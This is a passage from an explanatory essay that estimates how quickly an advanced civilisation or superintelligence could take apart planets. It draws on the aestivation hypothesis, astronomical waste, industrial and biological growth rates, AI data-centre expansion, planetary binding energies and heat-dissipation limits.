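Conversely, a civilisation could spread to other stars and hardly touch its own planets. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that a rational AI would see little point in expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that it would still want to explore and to keep distant backups in case of disaster. But backups would take little energy or material. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10^13 joules of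 kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of collector near the Earth in nine hours. Ivliev counts about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. One probe for each would weigh 100 tonnes in total, and their combined kinetic energy would equal less than three seconds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Safety is therefore a poor reason to take a planet apart, and a civilisation would need some other aim that keeps absorbing energy, such as computing.

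### Waiting for a colder universe

Even a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible might do better to wait. In 2016, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season.

Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961 and which sets a minimum cost for erasing information. A memory cell may hold a nought or a one. Resetting it to nought turns two possible states into one. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics don't let two different pasts lead to exactly the same present, so some trace of the difference must survive outside the cell, usually as extra disorder in the motion of nearby atoms. In other words, the surroundings get slightly warmer. The energy this takes is at least

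E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. In deep space, at 2.7 kelvins, it is less than a hundredth of that.

A computer can avoid most erasing by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to restore its original memory state. But it must still erase bits to create blank memory and to correct errors, so a civilisation with a finite supply of energy can do only a finite amount of computing.

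The universe cools as it expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the temperature of empty space will level off at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins in a little over a trillion years. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule will then be enough to erase 10^30 times as many bits as today. Converting the entire Earth into energy would then power about a hundred times as much computing as the whole observable universe could power now.

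They consider a machine running at 10^-8 kelvins more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects cause errors that further cooling can't prevent. By their formula, this reduces the gain from 10^30 to about 300 million. The wait falls to around 270 billion years, still more than 50 times the Sun's remaining life.

These sleepers would first expand and secure their raw materials, then leave automatic guards to stop anyone from using the resources early, including invaders, newly evolved civilisations and their own impatient members. A civilisation with limited aims could sleep at home without expanding, but Sandberg and colleagues consider this risky if expansionist civilisations exist. The hypothesis assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, can expand across large volumes of space, have solved their internal conflicts, and can hold their territory against others.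 It also assumes that at least some of them choose to sleep and that their sleep is hard to see.

However, a sleeping owner of the planets might leave them untouched for billions of years, since planets already store matter well. It might even let the Sun go on shining. A star like the Sun turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that enclosing stars to save their light would not be worth the effort.

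That conclusion depends on being able to turn ordinary matter into energy later, for instance by feeding it to a black hole. A civilisation that could use only fusion would lose its main fuel as the Sun burned, so it would have good reason to capture the sunlight quickly or put the Sun out.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out a more basic mistake. The disorder from an erased bit can go into anything that isn't already as disordered as possible, not only into the sky. Charles Bennett had worked out much of the theory of reversible computing that the hypothesis draws on.

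Take a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power a bit-erasing machine, which pushes disorder into the cold rock until the two rocks reach the same temperature. If S is the entropy of the rocks, a measure of their disorder, and S_max is the most they can have with their current energy, they can absorb

(S_max − S) / ln 2

bits. (Entropy here is in units of k.) The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the owner of the rocks gains nothing by waiting for it to fall.

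Today's universe is full of hot things near cold things. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting pays only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. By then, everything it owns is at a single temperature T_R, and the only difference left is between that matter and the sky. If the matter has heat capacity C and the sky is at temperature T, the civilisation can erase

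C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits. At this stage patience really does help. Waiting until the sky is 100 times colder than the matter gives about 300 times as many erasures as acting when it is half as warm. But even then the civilisation could put off its long sleep. It could build a huge empty container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use that as another place to put disorder. Any spare matter would be useful for building containers, so the cooling of the universe becomes an extra reason to seize matter, including matter that would otherwise be worthless.

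Bennett and colleagues built their own model because the original paper didn't give enough detail, and they warn that a realistic treatment of the expanding universe could upset both sides' conclusions about the far future. The example of the two rocks doesn't depend on any of that. It removes the main reason to leave resources unused, but it doesn't create a reason to hurry, since well-insulated rocks will be just as useful later. The reason to hurry is that sunlight escaping into a cold sky permanently wastes a usable temperature difference.

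Both papers therefore expect a civilisation to secure everything within reach early, but they disagree about what it would do next. A civilisation that chose to sleep would have to hold back for hundreds of billions of years. Sandberg and colleagues admit that a single unusual civilisation, or an unusual group inside one, could spoil the explanation, so their sleepers need guards. They argue that the guards could last, because a system that keeps slowly adding spare copies of itself has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

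### Wanting everything without hurrying

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Using Robert Bradbury's figures, Bostrom assumes that a computer powered by a whole star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain needs 10^17. The supercluster could therefore run about 10^38 human minds at once, and each century of delay loses roughly that many potential lives. Even if only biological humans count, and each star supports 10 billion of them, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

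Bostrom concludes from these numbers that safety matters more than speed, although they seem to be a reason to go as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent failure, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 per cent of a billion.

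The same reasoning works for the solar system alone. The thousand years of gradual adaptation that Bradbury expected is only one five-millionth of the time the Sun has left. A delay that long would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of permanent failure by more than one in five million.

This kind of caution justifies a pause only as long as waiting makes someone safer. Spreading out can itself reduce risk, because a single disaster is less likely to destroy a civilisation that lives in many places.

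The calculation also depends on whose future counts, and how much. Bostrom notes that someone who cares mainly about people already alive should put more weight on speed, since those people will die of old age if the technology arrives too late. An agent that discounts the future has an even stronger reason to hurry. At a discount rate of only 1 per cent a year, a thousand-year delay would reduce the present value of an outcome to about one part in 21,000. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to discount very little, because they will have removed most of the dangers that make the future uncertain. A young superintelligence surrounded by enemies would still face such dangers, so it would have more reason to discount.

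Rivals also change how much a civilisation loses by pausing. Suppose two equal powers start building at the same moment, their industries double at the same rate, and each keeps whatever it holds when the free material runs out. One of them pauses for a while at the start. The table compares its final share with what a lone civilisation would lose by pausing for the same length of time.

| Length of pause | Loss to a lone civilisation, as a share of the Sun's remaining output | Share left against a rival, if industry doubles every year | Share left against a rival, if industry doubles every fortnight |
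|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 4 parts in 100 billion | 47% | 3% |
| 1 year | 2 parts in 10 billion | 33% | 1 part in 67 million |
| 10 years | 2 parts in a billion | 0.1% | effectively nothing |

With fortnightly doubling, a ten-week safety check would cause the lone civilisation no noticeable loss, but the racing power would lose almost all of its half. Even if the check guaranteed success, a racing power that cared only about its own share would accept the pause only if it rated its chance of success without the check below about 6 per cent.

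The race is less severe when the two sides want similar things, because each can expect the other to use the resources fairly well. The race ends if both sides pause together, but each must be able to verify that the other has stopped. Verification matters more as doubling times get shorter, because a ten-week head start is much easier to hide than a ten-year one.

### Limits a civilisation sets for itself

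People sometimes limit their own growth, and an advanced civilisation might too. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. The Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so consumption cannot keep doubling. They infer that fast-growing civilisations either slow down or collapse. They mention Easter Island as an example of collapse, although genetic evidence published in 2024 suggests that its population didn't collapse before Europeans arrived. Their example of slow growth is the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are as intelligent as anyone else and haven't expanded exponentially.

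Haqq-Misra and Baum's argument shows that growth must eventually stop, but not that it must stop soon. They accept that a civilisation might grow safely until it had settled a whole solar system, and by then the reorganisation would be largely complete. If the civilisation later collapsed, any planet it had dismantled, such as Mercury, would stay dismantled. The argument also has to apply to every civilisation. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) objects that if only some civilisations face this limit before they start to colonise the galaxy, the others are enough to restore the Fermi paradox.

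A civilisation could also choose to limit its growth well before it had to. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while its economy is growing exponentially. If the use of new material grew by 3.5 per cent a year, it would double every 20 years and reach the limit after about 400 years, leaving three more doublings, or 60 years, in which to stop before everything was used. The limit would still be generous, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

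The warning time depends on the pace of growth. Three doublings take 60 years at 3.5 per cent a year, but only six weeks at one doubling a fortnight. An industry growing that fast would need a much earlier limit or a quicker way to stop.

The rule wouldn't necessarily protect Mercury. It limits the total amount of material used, and Elvis and Milligan say it doesn't apply to any particular object. Mercury has about 5 per cent of the combined mass of the rocky planets and moons, excluding the Earth, so a civilisation could take the whole planet apart and stay within the one-eighth limit.

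Protecting a particular place needs a different kind of rule. Elvis and Milligan describe a proposal by Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck for "planetary parks" on Mars, where visitors would leave no waste or spacecraft parts, follow set routes, and sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles. A superintelligence might likewise protect planets because it found them beautiful or scientifically interesting, or because people asked it to. Bennett and colleagues remark, not very seriously, that one might hope a few stars would survive as a public art project.

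A planet kept as a park is lost if its protection fails even once. If the chance of failure is 0.1 per cent a year, the planet has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Permanent protection is therefore very hard to maintain. But the short timetables for reorganising the planets range from days to a few centuries, so protection that lasted only a thousand years would be enough to prove them wrong.

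The closest thing to a legal limit today is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which all the major spacefaring countries have joined. It bars nations from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. But the treaty doesn't mention mining. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract, and nobody has settled how much of a planet a company could remove before that counted as appropriation.

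The treaty binds states, so a superintelligence that no state controlled would not be a party to it. A state can also withdraw on one year's notice. At the present pace of industry, a year gives other governments some time to respond. But if industry doubled every fortnight from its present size, it would double 26 times in that year and reach about a quarter of the mass of Mercury. Restraining growth that fast would probably require automated inspectors that can shut factories down and are already in place when the growth begins. Elvis and Milligan advise agreeing on limits before anyone has a stake in breaking them, and this would matter even more if industry grew that quickly.

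## How fast life and industry have changed the Earth so far

Scientists have measured or estimated how quickly rivers, microbes and human industry have each changed the Earth, whereas a doubling time of a fortnight is an assumption about machines that nobody has built.

### Rock, water and air

Tectonic plates, the slabs of rock that carry the continents and the ocean floor, move about as fast as fingernails grow, according to the US Geological Survey's *How fast do tectonic plates move?*. The Survey gives an average of 2.5 centimetres a year for the ridge down the middle of the Atlantic. At that rate, an ocean would take 200 million years to open to a width of 5,000 kilometres.

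Erosion is slower still. Syracuse University reports the geologist Bruce Wilkinson's estimate that wind, water and ice have lowered the land by an average of about 16 metres per million years since complex animals became common. Land stands roughly 800 metres above the sea on average, so at that rate erosion would take about 50 million years to flatten it if nothing pushed it up again. Before people interfered, rivers carried about 15.5 billion tonnes of sediment to the sea each year, according to Science News' *Muddy Waters*.

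Microbes changed the planet more deeply when they added oxygen to the air, but this took far longer than their speed of reproduction would suggest. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* (Wang and Li, 2026) divides the process into three main steps. Oxygen first became a lasting part of the air between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. It rose again between 1.3 and 1.0 billion years ago, and approached its present level only about 410 million years ago. At each step, rocks on land or iron, sulphur and carbon in the sea reacted with the new oxygen and removed much of it. *A 200-million year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation* (2021) finds that even during the first step, oxygen kept rising above and falling below a hundred-thousandth of its present level for about 200 million years.

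The microbes that produced the Earth's oxygen may have appeared a billion years before the first big rise in atmospheric oxygen. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) uses a computer model of the early Earth to study this delay. In the model, small amounts of oxygen don't last, because oxygen and methane destroy each other in sunlight. If oxygen production exceeds the supply of oxygen-consuming gases by a wide enough margin, an ozone layer forms and slows those reactions. Oxygen then lasts about a thousand times longer, and its level jumps.

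Horne and colleagues varied the dates at which two abilities evolved: photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use. The earlier photosynthesis began, the longer oxygen took to rise. If it began less than 3 billion years ago, oxygen rose almost at once. Without nitrogen fixation, the air stayed almost free of oxygen until fungi colonised the land 750 million years ago. When microbes could fix nitrogen, they ran short of phosphorus instead. Most phosphorus came from the weathering of continents, which were still small, and the oxygen-poor sea trapped much of what arrived. Some geologists disagree that phosphorus was scarce, because certain ancient rocks suggest that it was as plentiful as today. If so, some other shortage must have held the microbes back.

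### One bacterium with unlimited food

Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. Suppose one cell weighs 5 × 10^-16 kg and all its descendants keep up that pace. After n divisions they weigh

5 × 10^-16 × 2^n kg.

The Earth weighs 6 × 10^24 kg, so the colony matches its mass after about 133 divisions. At three divisions an hour, that takes 44 hours.

A colony of cells that doubles every 20 minutes never grows to the mass of the Earth, and rough sums show how early it would fail. A kilogram of new cells holds about 6 million joules of chemical energy, so the colony needs at least 5,000 watts per kilogram. After 32 hours it would weigh about 34 billion tonnes and need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but it would still be 37 doublings short of the Earth's mass. Eating every other living thing on the planet would bring it to a couple of trillion tonnes, which is less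 than a billionth of the Earth's mass. In the last 20 minutes before it matched the Earth, the ball of cells would also have to expand outward by 2,300 kilometres, or nearly 2 kilometres a second, and no food would reach the cells in the middle.

Real bacteria and their relatives, the archaea, have had more than 3 billion years to multiply, enough time for about 80 trillion divisions at 20 minutes each. They now contain about 30 billion tonnes of carbon, according to the figures in Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*. That carbon is 5 trillionths of the Earth's mass.

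A replicator's maximum copying speed is therefore a poor predictor of how fast it will convert its surroundings. Copying speed determines the rate of conversion only while every input is plentiful. After that, the rate depends on whichever essential input arrives most slowly.

But intelligent beings, unlike bacteria, can change their inputs without evolving. People have done this with both nutrients in Horne and colleagues' model. Chemists learned to fix nitrogen on an industrial scale in the early 20th century, and factories now fix about 150 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as all living things fix in the model. Companies mine phosphorus, so farmers don't have to wait for rain to dissolve it out of the hills.

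I think the reply is right that intelligence removes shortages, but the reply doesn't establish how much faster growth becomes. Once one shortage is solved, the next one limits growth, just as a shortage of phosphorus did in the model after nitrogen fixation. Human industry is the only example so far of growth directed by intelligence, so its record is the best available test.

### What people have built and moved

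Elhacham and colleagues compared the mass of everything people have made with the mass of everything alive. They estimated the human-made mass from yearly records of materials since 1900, counting solid objects still in use, from roads to phones, but not demolished buildings or soil and rock that people had only moved out of the way. They estimated the living mass, excluding water, from field and satellite surveys and 15 computer models of vegetation, because plants make up about 90 per cent of living mass.

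Human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes in 1900, or 3 per cent of living mass. The two became equal, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of living mass, which could easily be 16 per cent too high or too low. Counting demolished material as human-made mass moves the date back to 2013, and counting the water in living things moves it forward to 2037. The records of materials end in 2015, so the figures for later years are extrapolations.

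Human-made mass grew from 35 billion to 1.1 trillion tonnes in 120 years, which is five doublings, or one every 24 years. Elhacham and colleagues put the recent doubling time at roughly 20 years. Growth peaked after the Second World War at just over 5 per cent a year, a rate that doubles the mass in about 14 years.

Human-made mass is still only about 2 parts in ten billion of the Earth's mass. People add about 30 billion tonnes a year, and at that fixed rate they would need 200 billion years to match the planet. If human-made mass instead kept doubling every 20 years, it would match the top three metres of the land, the layer that Leitl thought machines could transform in days, in about 185 years, and the whole Earth in about 650. This simple extrapolation of ordinary human growth reaches the Earth's mass within Bradbury's thousand years, without any superintelligence.

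That extrapolation is no more reliable than the one about horse manure. Most human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, which don't make more of themselves. The doubling time of human-made mass therefore measures how fast an industrial society accumulates things, and a society that put more of its output into new factories could grow faster.

People also move far more material than they keep. *Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force* (Cooper, Brown and colleagues, 2018) uses mining statistics to estimate that mining and construction shifted at least 316 billion tonnes of rock and soil in 2015, more than 24 times what the world's major rivers carry to the sea in a year. The table shows how long each process would take, at a constant rate, to handle a mass equal to the Earth's.

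| Process | Billion tonnes a year | Time to handle one Earth mass |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers carrying sediment to the sea, before human influence | 15.5 | 390 billion years |
| People adding to the objects they use | 30 | 200 billion years |
| People moving rock and soil | 316 | 19 billion years |

Estimates of when people began moving more material than nature differ by about a thousand years. Cooper and colleagues put it in the mid-1950s, counting only mining and construction. A version of *Humans as Geologic Agents* that includes farming puts it late in the first millennium AD. The sources agree better on the size of the change. According to Eos' *European colonists dramatically increased North American erosion rates*, people in North America moved as much material in the past century as natural processes would in 700 to 3,000 years, which is 7 to 30 times the natural rate.

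An earlier version of the same talk, Wilkinson (2002), *Humans as Geologic Agents*, cites an estimate that people have moved about 16,000 cubic kilometres of soil and rock throughout history. This is about 15 billionths of the Earth's volume, and nearly all of it came from a thin surface layer. No person or other living thing is known to have reorganised the deep interior of a planet.

### Energy

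World energy supply passed 600 billion billion joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of 19 terawatts, or about one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 5 parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's total output.

Syvitski, Waters and colleagues estimate in *Extraordinary human energy consumption and resultant geological impacts* that people have used more energy since about 1950 than in the previous 11,700 years. The total since 1950 is about 2.2 × 10^22 joules, which is as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half.

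Energy use has grown sixfold since the Energy Institute's review first appeared 75 editions ago, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, which is one doubling every 29 years. If that pace continued for about 380 years, people would use energy as fast as the Earth receives it from the Sun. After about 1,300 years, they would use it as fast as the Sun gives it off. Waste heat would cause trouble on the Earth long before the first of those dates.

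In 2025, the world's total energy use grew more slowly than its average rate since the 1950s, although AI was already attracting enormous investment. Supply grew by 1.7 per cent, a rate that would double it in 41 years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) measured growth in demand at 1.3 per cent, as Razzouk (2026) reports in *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*.

### Data centres on Earth and in orbit

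The AI industry is growing at a very different rate. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) summarises the IEA's latest outlook, which tracks 93 data centres built specifically for AI. Their estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, doubling about every seven months. Another ten doublings at that rate would take about six years and bring their capacity up to the world's present rate of energy use.

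The IEA projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. World electricity use should reach 33,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres would account for about 3 per cent, up from a little under 2 per cent in 2025.

AI data centres can double in seven months because they are small compared with the economy that supplies them. Other industries make their chips, transformers and turbines, and data centres can grow quickly by taking a larger share of that output. Bacteria in a fresh dish of food grow quickly for the same reason. As data centres get larger, their growth has to slow towards that of their suppliers, unless the suppliers speed up too. The IEA already sees shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment, which it expects to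 last for years, as well as delays in connecting new sites to the grid.

Some companies hope to escape the limits on land and power by moving into orbit. In January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites designed as data centres. According to *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in February that within five years the company would launch more AI capacity every year than the total then running on the ground. He estimated that this would take about 10,000 launches a year.

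| | Already done | Planned, requested or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The 93 AI data centres | 17 gigawatts by September 2026 | about 50 gigawatts when complete |
| Computing satellites | a test satellite with an AI server, launched in November 2025 | up to a million |
| SpaceX's orbital launches | 165 in 2025 | about 10,000 a year |

Going from 165 launches to 10,000 in five years would take six doublings, one every ten months. Musk bases his case that this is possible partly on aviation, which manages more than 100,000 flights a day. But airliners don't have to reach orbit, and Starship, the rocket he was counting on, was still in development when he made the prediction.

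Even a complete fleet would be tiny by the standards of the solar system. Suppose each satellite weighed 2 tonnes and ran on 100 kilowatts. A million of them would weigh as much as people add to their buildings, roads and other objects in 35 minutes. They would use 100 gigawatts, close to the average power that the IEA expects all data centres to draw in 2030. That power would have to double 52 times to match the Sun's whole output. The plan matters more for its source of energy than for its size, because the sunlight available in space is billions of times what reaches the Earth. But the factories would still be on the ground, so the number of satellites could grow only as fast as industry on Earth could build and launch them.

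### Energy per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson sees the Singularity as the latest step in a trend as old as the universe. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he measures a system's complexity by the power that flows through each kilogram of it. The figure is 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, about 1 for plants, 2 for the human body, 15 for the human brain, 50 for modern society and about 2,300 for a Boeing 707.

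Chaisson argues that this measure has risen faster and faster for nearly 14 billion years. It rose almost tenfold in plants over a few hundred million years, and more than twentyfold in aircraft between the Wright brothers' engine of 1903 and the 707 of 1959. He concludes that a technological Singularity is probably coming, but that it will be no more fundamental than earlier transitions such as the origin of life.

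The figures support the idea that technology changes faster than living bodies do. They are much weaker evidence about the future, as Chaisson accepts. He says the data aren't reliable enough to show whether machines will overtake people, and that many of the individual trends level off, like the growth of microbes in a dish. Theodore Modis, in a reply printed with the chapter, goes further and expects the overall rise to slow soon. He also doubts that the measure captures complexity, since a jet engine scores a thousand times higher on it than a mammal.

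The result also depends on what is weighed. Chaisson gets 50 watts per kilogram for modern society by dividing its energy use by the mass of people's bodies, leaving out everything they have built. Including human-made mass lowers the figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, well below that of a plant. This lower figure has also been falling, because energy use has grown about sixfold since the early 1950s, while human-made mass, doubling roughly every 20 years, has grown more than tenfold.

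The bigger problem for the claim about planets is that the measure gives the rate of energy use per kilogram, regardless of how much matter the system contains. An aircraft can score very highly while the planet stays almost unchanged. A civilisation that turned all of Mercury into machinery and ran it on the Sun's entire output would use about 1,200 watts per kilogram, roughly half the figure for a Boeing 707.

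## Limits set by energy and heat

Some limits apply at any rate of growth and any level of intelligence. Pulling matter away from a planet takes a minimum amount of energy, and the machines that do this give off heat that must be removed.

### The energy needed to pull a planet apart

A planet's binding energy is the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity, until the pieces are too far apart to fall back together. One way to calculate it is to add up the energy needed to carry away each layer of the planet, from the outside in.

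Suppose the planet has the same density ρ throughout. When the machines have peeled it down to radius r, the ball that remains has mass

m = (4/3)πρr³

and the next layer, of thickness dr, has mass dm = 4πρr² dr. Carrying that layer far away takes energy Gm dm/r, where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in standard units. Putting in the two masses gives

(16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr

for each layer, and adding up the layers from the centre to the full radius R gives (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. The planet's whole mass M is (4/3)πρR³, so the total can be written without the density:

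U = 3GM²/5R

For the Earth, U is 2.24 × 10^32 joules, or 37.5 million joules per kilogram, about what a kilogram of fat releases when it burns. The true figure is 11 per cent higher, because the Earth is denser in the middle.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Dividing each binding energy by that number gives the shortest time in which sunlight could supply that much energy.

| Body | Binding energy, if the density is uniform | Time at the Sun's full output |
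|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2 × 10^29 joules | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 joules | about 80 minutes |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 joules | about a week |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10^35 joules | about 18 years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 joules | about 170 years |
| Sun | 2.3 × 10^41 joules | about 20 million years |

The times rise steeply because binding energy grows with the square of the mass. Jupiter is 318 times as heavy as the Earth but takes about 9,000 times as much energy to pull apart. The Sun's real binding energy is more than double the figure in the table because its core is so dense.

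Bradbury's 1999 estimates pass this test. He allowed 60 years for Saturn and 600 for Jupiter, each a little over three times the minimum, and 11 days for Mercury, about 200 times the minimum.

These times are not forecasts, because they assume that no energy is wasted and that the civilisation already captures all of the Sun's light, which means it has already found the material to build an enormous number of collectors. An industry with only the sunlight that falls on the Earth would need about 41 million years to take the planet apart, and one with humanity's present power supply would need 370 billion years.

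The times in the table are not strict minimums either, because sunlight is not the only source of energy. Leitl suggested that the hydrogen in the giant planets might serve as fusion fuel. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 6 × 10^14 joules, so fusing two millionths of Jupiter would release enough energy to lift the rest. A civilisation with good fusion reactors could therefore dismantle Jupiter in less than the 170 years given in the table, if it could get rid of the heat.

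### Getting rid of the heat

A planet sits in a vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a perfectly black surface of area A radiates at temperature T, measured in kelvins:

P = σAT⁴

The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, a surface's absolute temperature only doubles when it has to shed 16 times as much heat. But dismantling a planet involves so much energy that the surface still gets very hot.

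Suppose machines take the Earth apart in one year and only 1 per cent of the lifting energy turns into heat at the surface, a smaller share than most large electric motors lose. The lifting takes 7.1 × 10^24 watts, so the loss is 7.1 × 10^22 watts. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that is 140 million watts per square metre. The surface would have to reach about 7,000 K to radiate that much. This is hotter than the surface of the Sun, which is at about 5,800 K, and no known material stays solid at either temperature.

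Spreading the job over a thousand years would divide the rate of heating by a thousand and the temperature by the fourth root of a thousand, or 5.6. The surface would then be at about 1,250 K, hot enough to melt silver. The one-year and thousand-year temperatures are both slightly too low, because they assume the Earth keeps its present surface area throughout. If the machines removed rock at a steady rate, the planet's gravity and radiating surface would shrink together, and the temperature would stay at about 8,000 K for the one-year job or 1,400 K for the thousand-year one.

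Bradbury's thousand years would be far too short for people living on a planet while machines took it apart. If 1 per cent of the lifting energy were lost as heat at the surface, the work would have to take about 160,000 years to keep the surface below the boiling point of water, and about 58 million years to keep the warming under one degree. Finishing in a thousand years without boiling the sea would mean limiting these losses to one part in 16,000.

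A thousand years is longer than necessary for machines that don't need a living surface. Sapphire softens at 2,070 K, and equipment that could work at that temperature might finish in one or two centuries with the same 1 per cent loss. Bradbury's number is therefore a reasonable rough guess for the whole planet, but it isn't a physical limit, and it doesn't apply to small bodies or the Earth's thin outer layer.

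Building things out of the rock could produce much more heat than lifting it. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses Eric Drexler's estimate that rearranging carbon-rich matter molecule by molecule gives off about 100 million joules per kilogram of product, unless the designers make a special effort to save energy. Losing 1 per cent of the lifting energy as heat would release only 375,000 joules per kilogram. At Drexler's figure, machines that rebuilt the whole Earth at its surface over a thousand years would heat the surface to about 5,000 K.

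The 100-kilometre cooling towers that Bradbury imagined would carry heat above the atmosphere, but they would hardly increase the amount that escapes, because towers standing side by side radiate mostly onto one another. A group of objects at one temperature can't radiate more than a black sphere at the same temperature that just encloses them. The sphere enclosing these towers would have only 3 per cent more area than the Earth.

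To do the one-year job with radiators at 1,000 K, a civilisation would need a radiating sphere about 50 times as wide as the Earth, reaching four-fifths of the way to the Moon. It could make the radiators smaller by running them hotter than the machinery, as a refrigerator does with the coils on its back, but the heat pumps needed would use energy and add heat of their own.

Moving the construction into orbit would help more. The machines on the ground would only have to dig and lift, and the 100 million joules per kilogram would be released in space. As Leitl noted, small blocks can cool there by radiating heat into a sky only a few degrees above absolute zero.

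The departing rock could carry away the heat from the launchers. Warming a kilogram of rock by one degree takes roughly 1,000 joules, so each kilogram could absorb the whole 1 per cent loss by warming less than 400 degrees. This would work well for cold rock from the crust, but most of the Earth is already hotter than the machinery could stand, so it couldn't cool the launchers. The interior also holds around 10^31 joules of heat, about 5 per cent of the binding energy, which has to escape either at the surface or from the rock after it leaves.

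Heat therefore rules out taking the Earth apart in a year by any method that leaves even 1 per cent of the lifting energy at the surface as heat. The minimum time depends on the method, because a civilisation that spread its work through space could go faster.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

Converting the Earth's biosphere would not require lifting matter against gravity. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed nanotechnology called this the gray goo problem.

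Drexler later gave the scenario much less weight, calling it an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). He and Chris Phoenix had argued that a desktop-sized factory with microscopic parts could make the same products more simply and efficiently than a swarm of tiny self-copying machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator needs. Drexler still held that physical law allows such a replicator, and he considered deliberate misuse of the technology the main danger. If he is right, an accident is unlikely, but that doesn't settle how quickly a superintelligence could convert the living surface if it set out to.

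Freitas tried to find the physical limits. He estimated that the smallest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms. It would have two arms, each making a million precise placements a second, and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. With unlimited supplies, one such machine and its copies would match the mass of all the carbon in living things after 109 doublings, which would take three hours.

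Several obstacles are fairly weak. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take more than three weeks to spread across the world from one starting point, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Designs from 2000 use a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things. Waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, taking five days instead of three hours, though better designs might use less sulphur. Burning all living matter would use up only half a per cent of the oxygen in the air.

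Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas put the mass of living things at 5 trillion tonnes, so converting all of it at 100 million joules per kilogram would release 5 × 10^23 joules. He treated the Earth as a nearly black ball, which balances the incoming sunlight at 281 K. If it warms by 4 degrees, it radiates about 10^16 watts more. At that rate, it would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months, to radiate away the heat from the conversion. He chose 4 degrees because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately.

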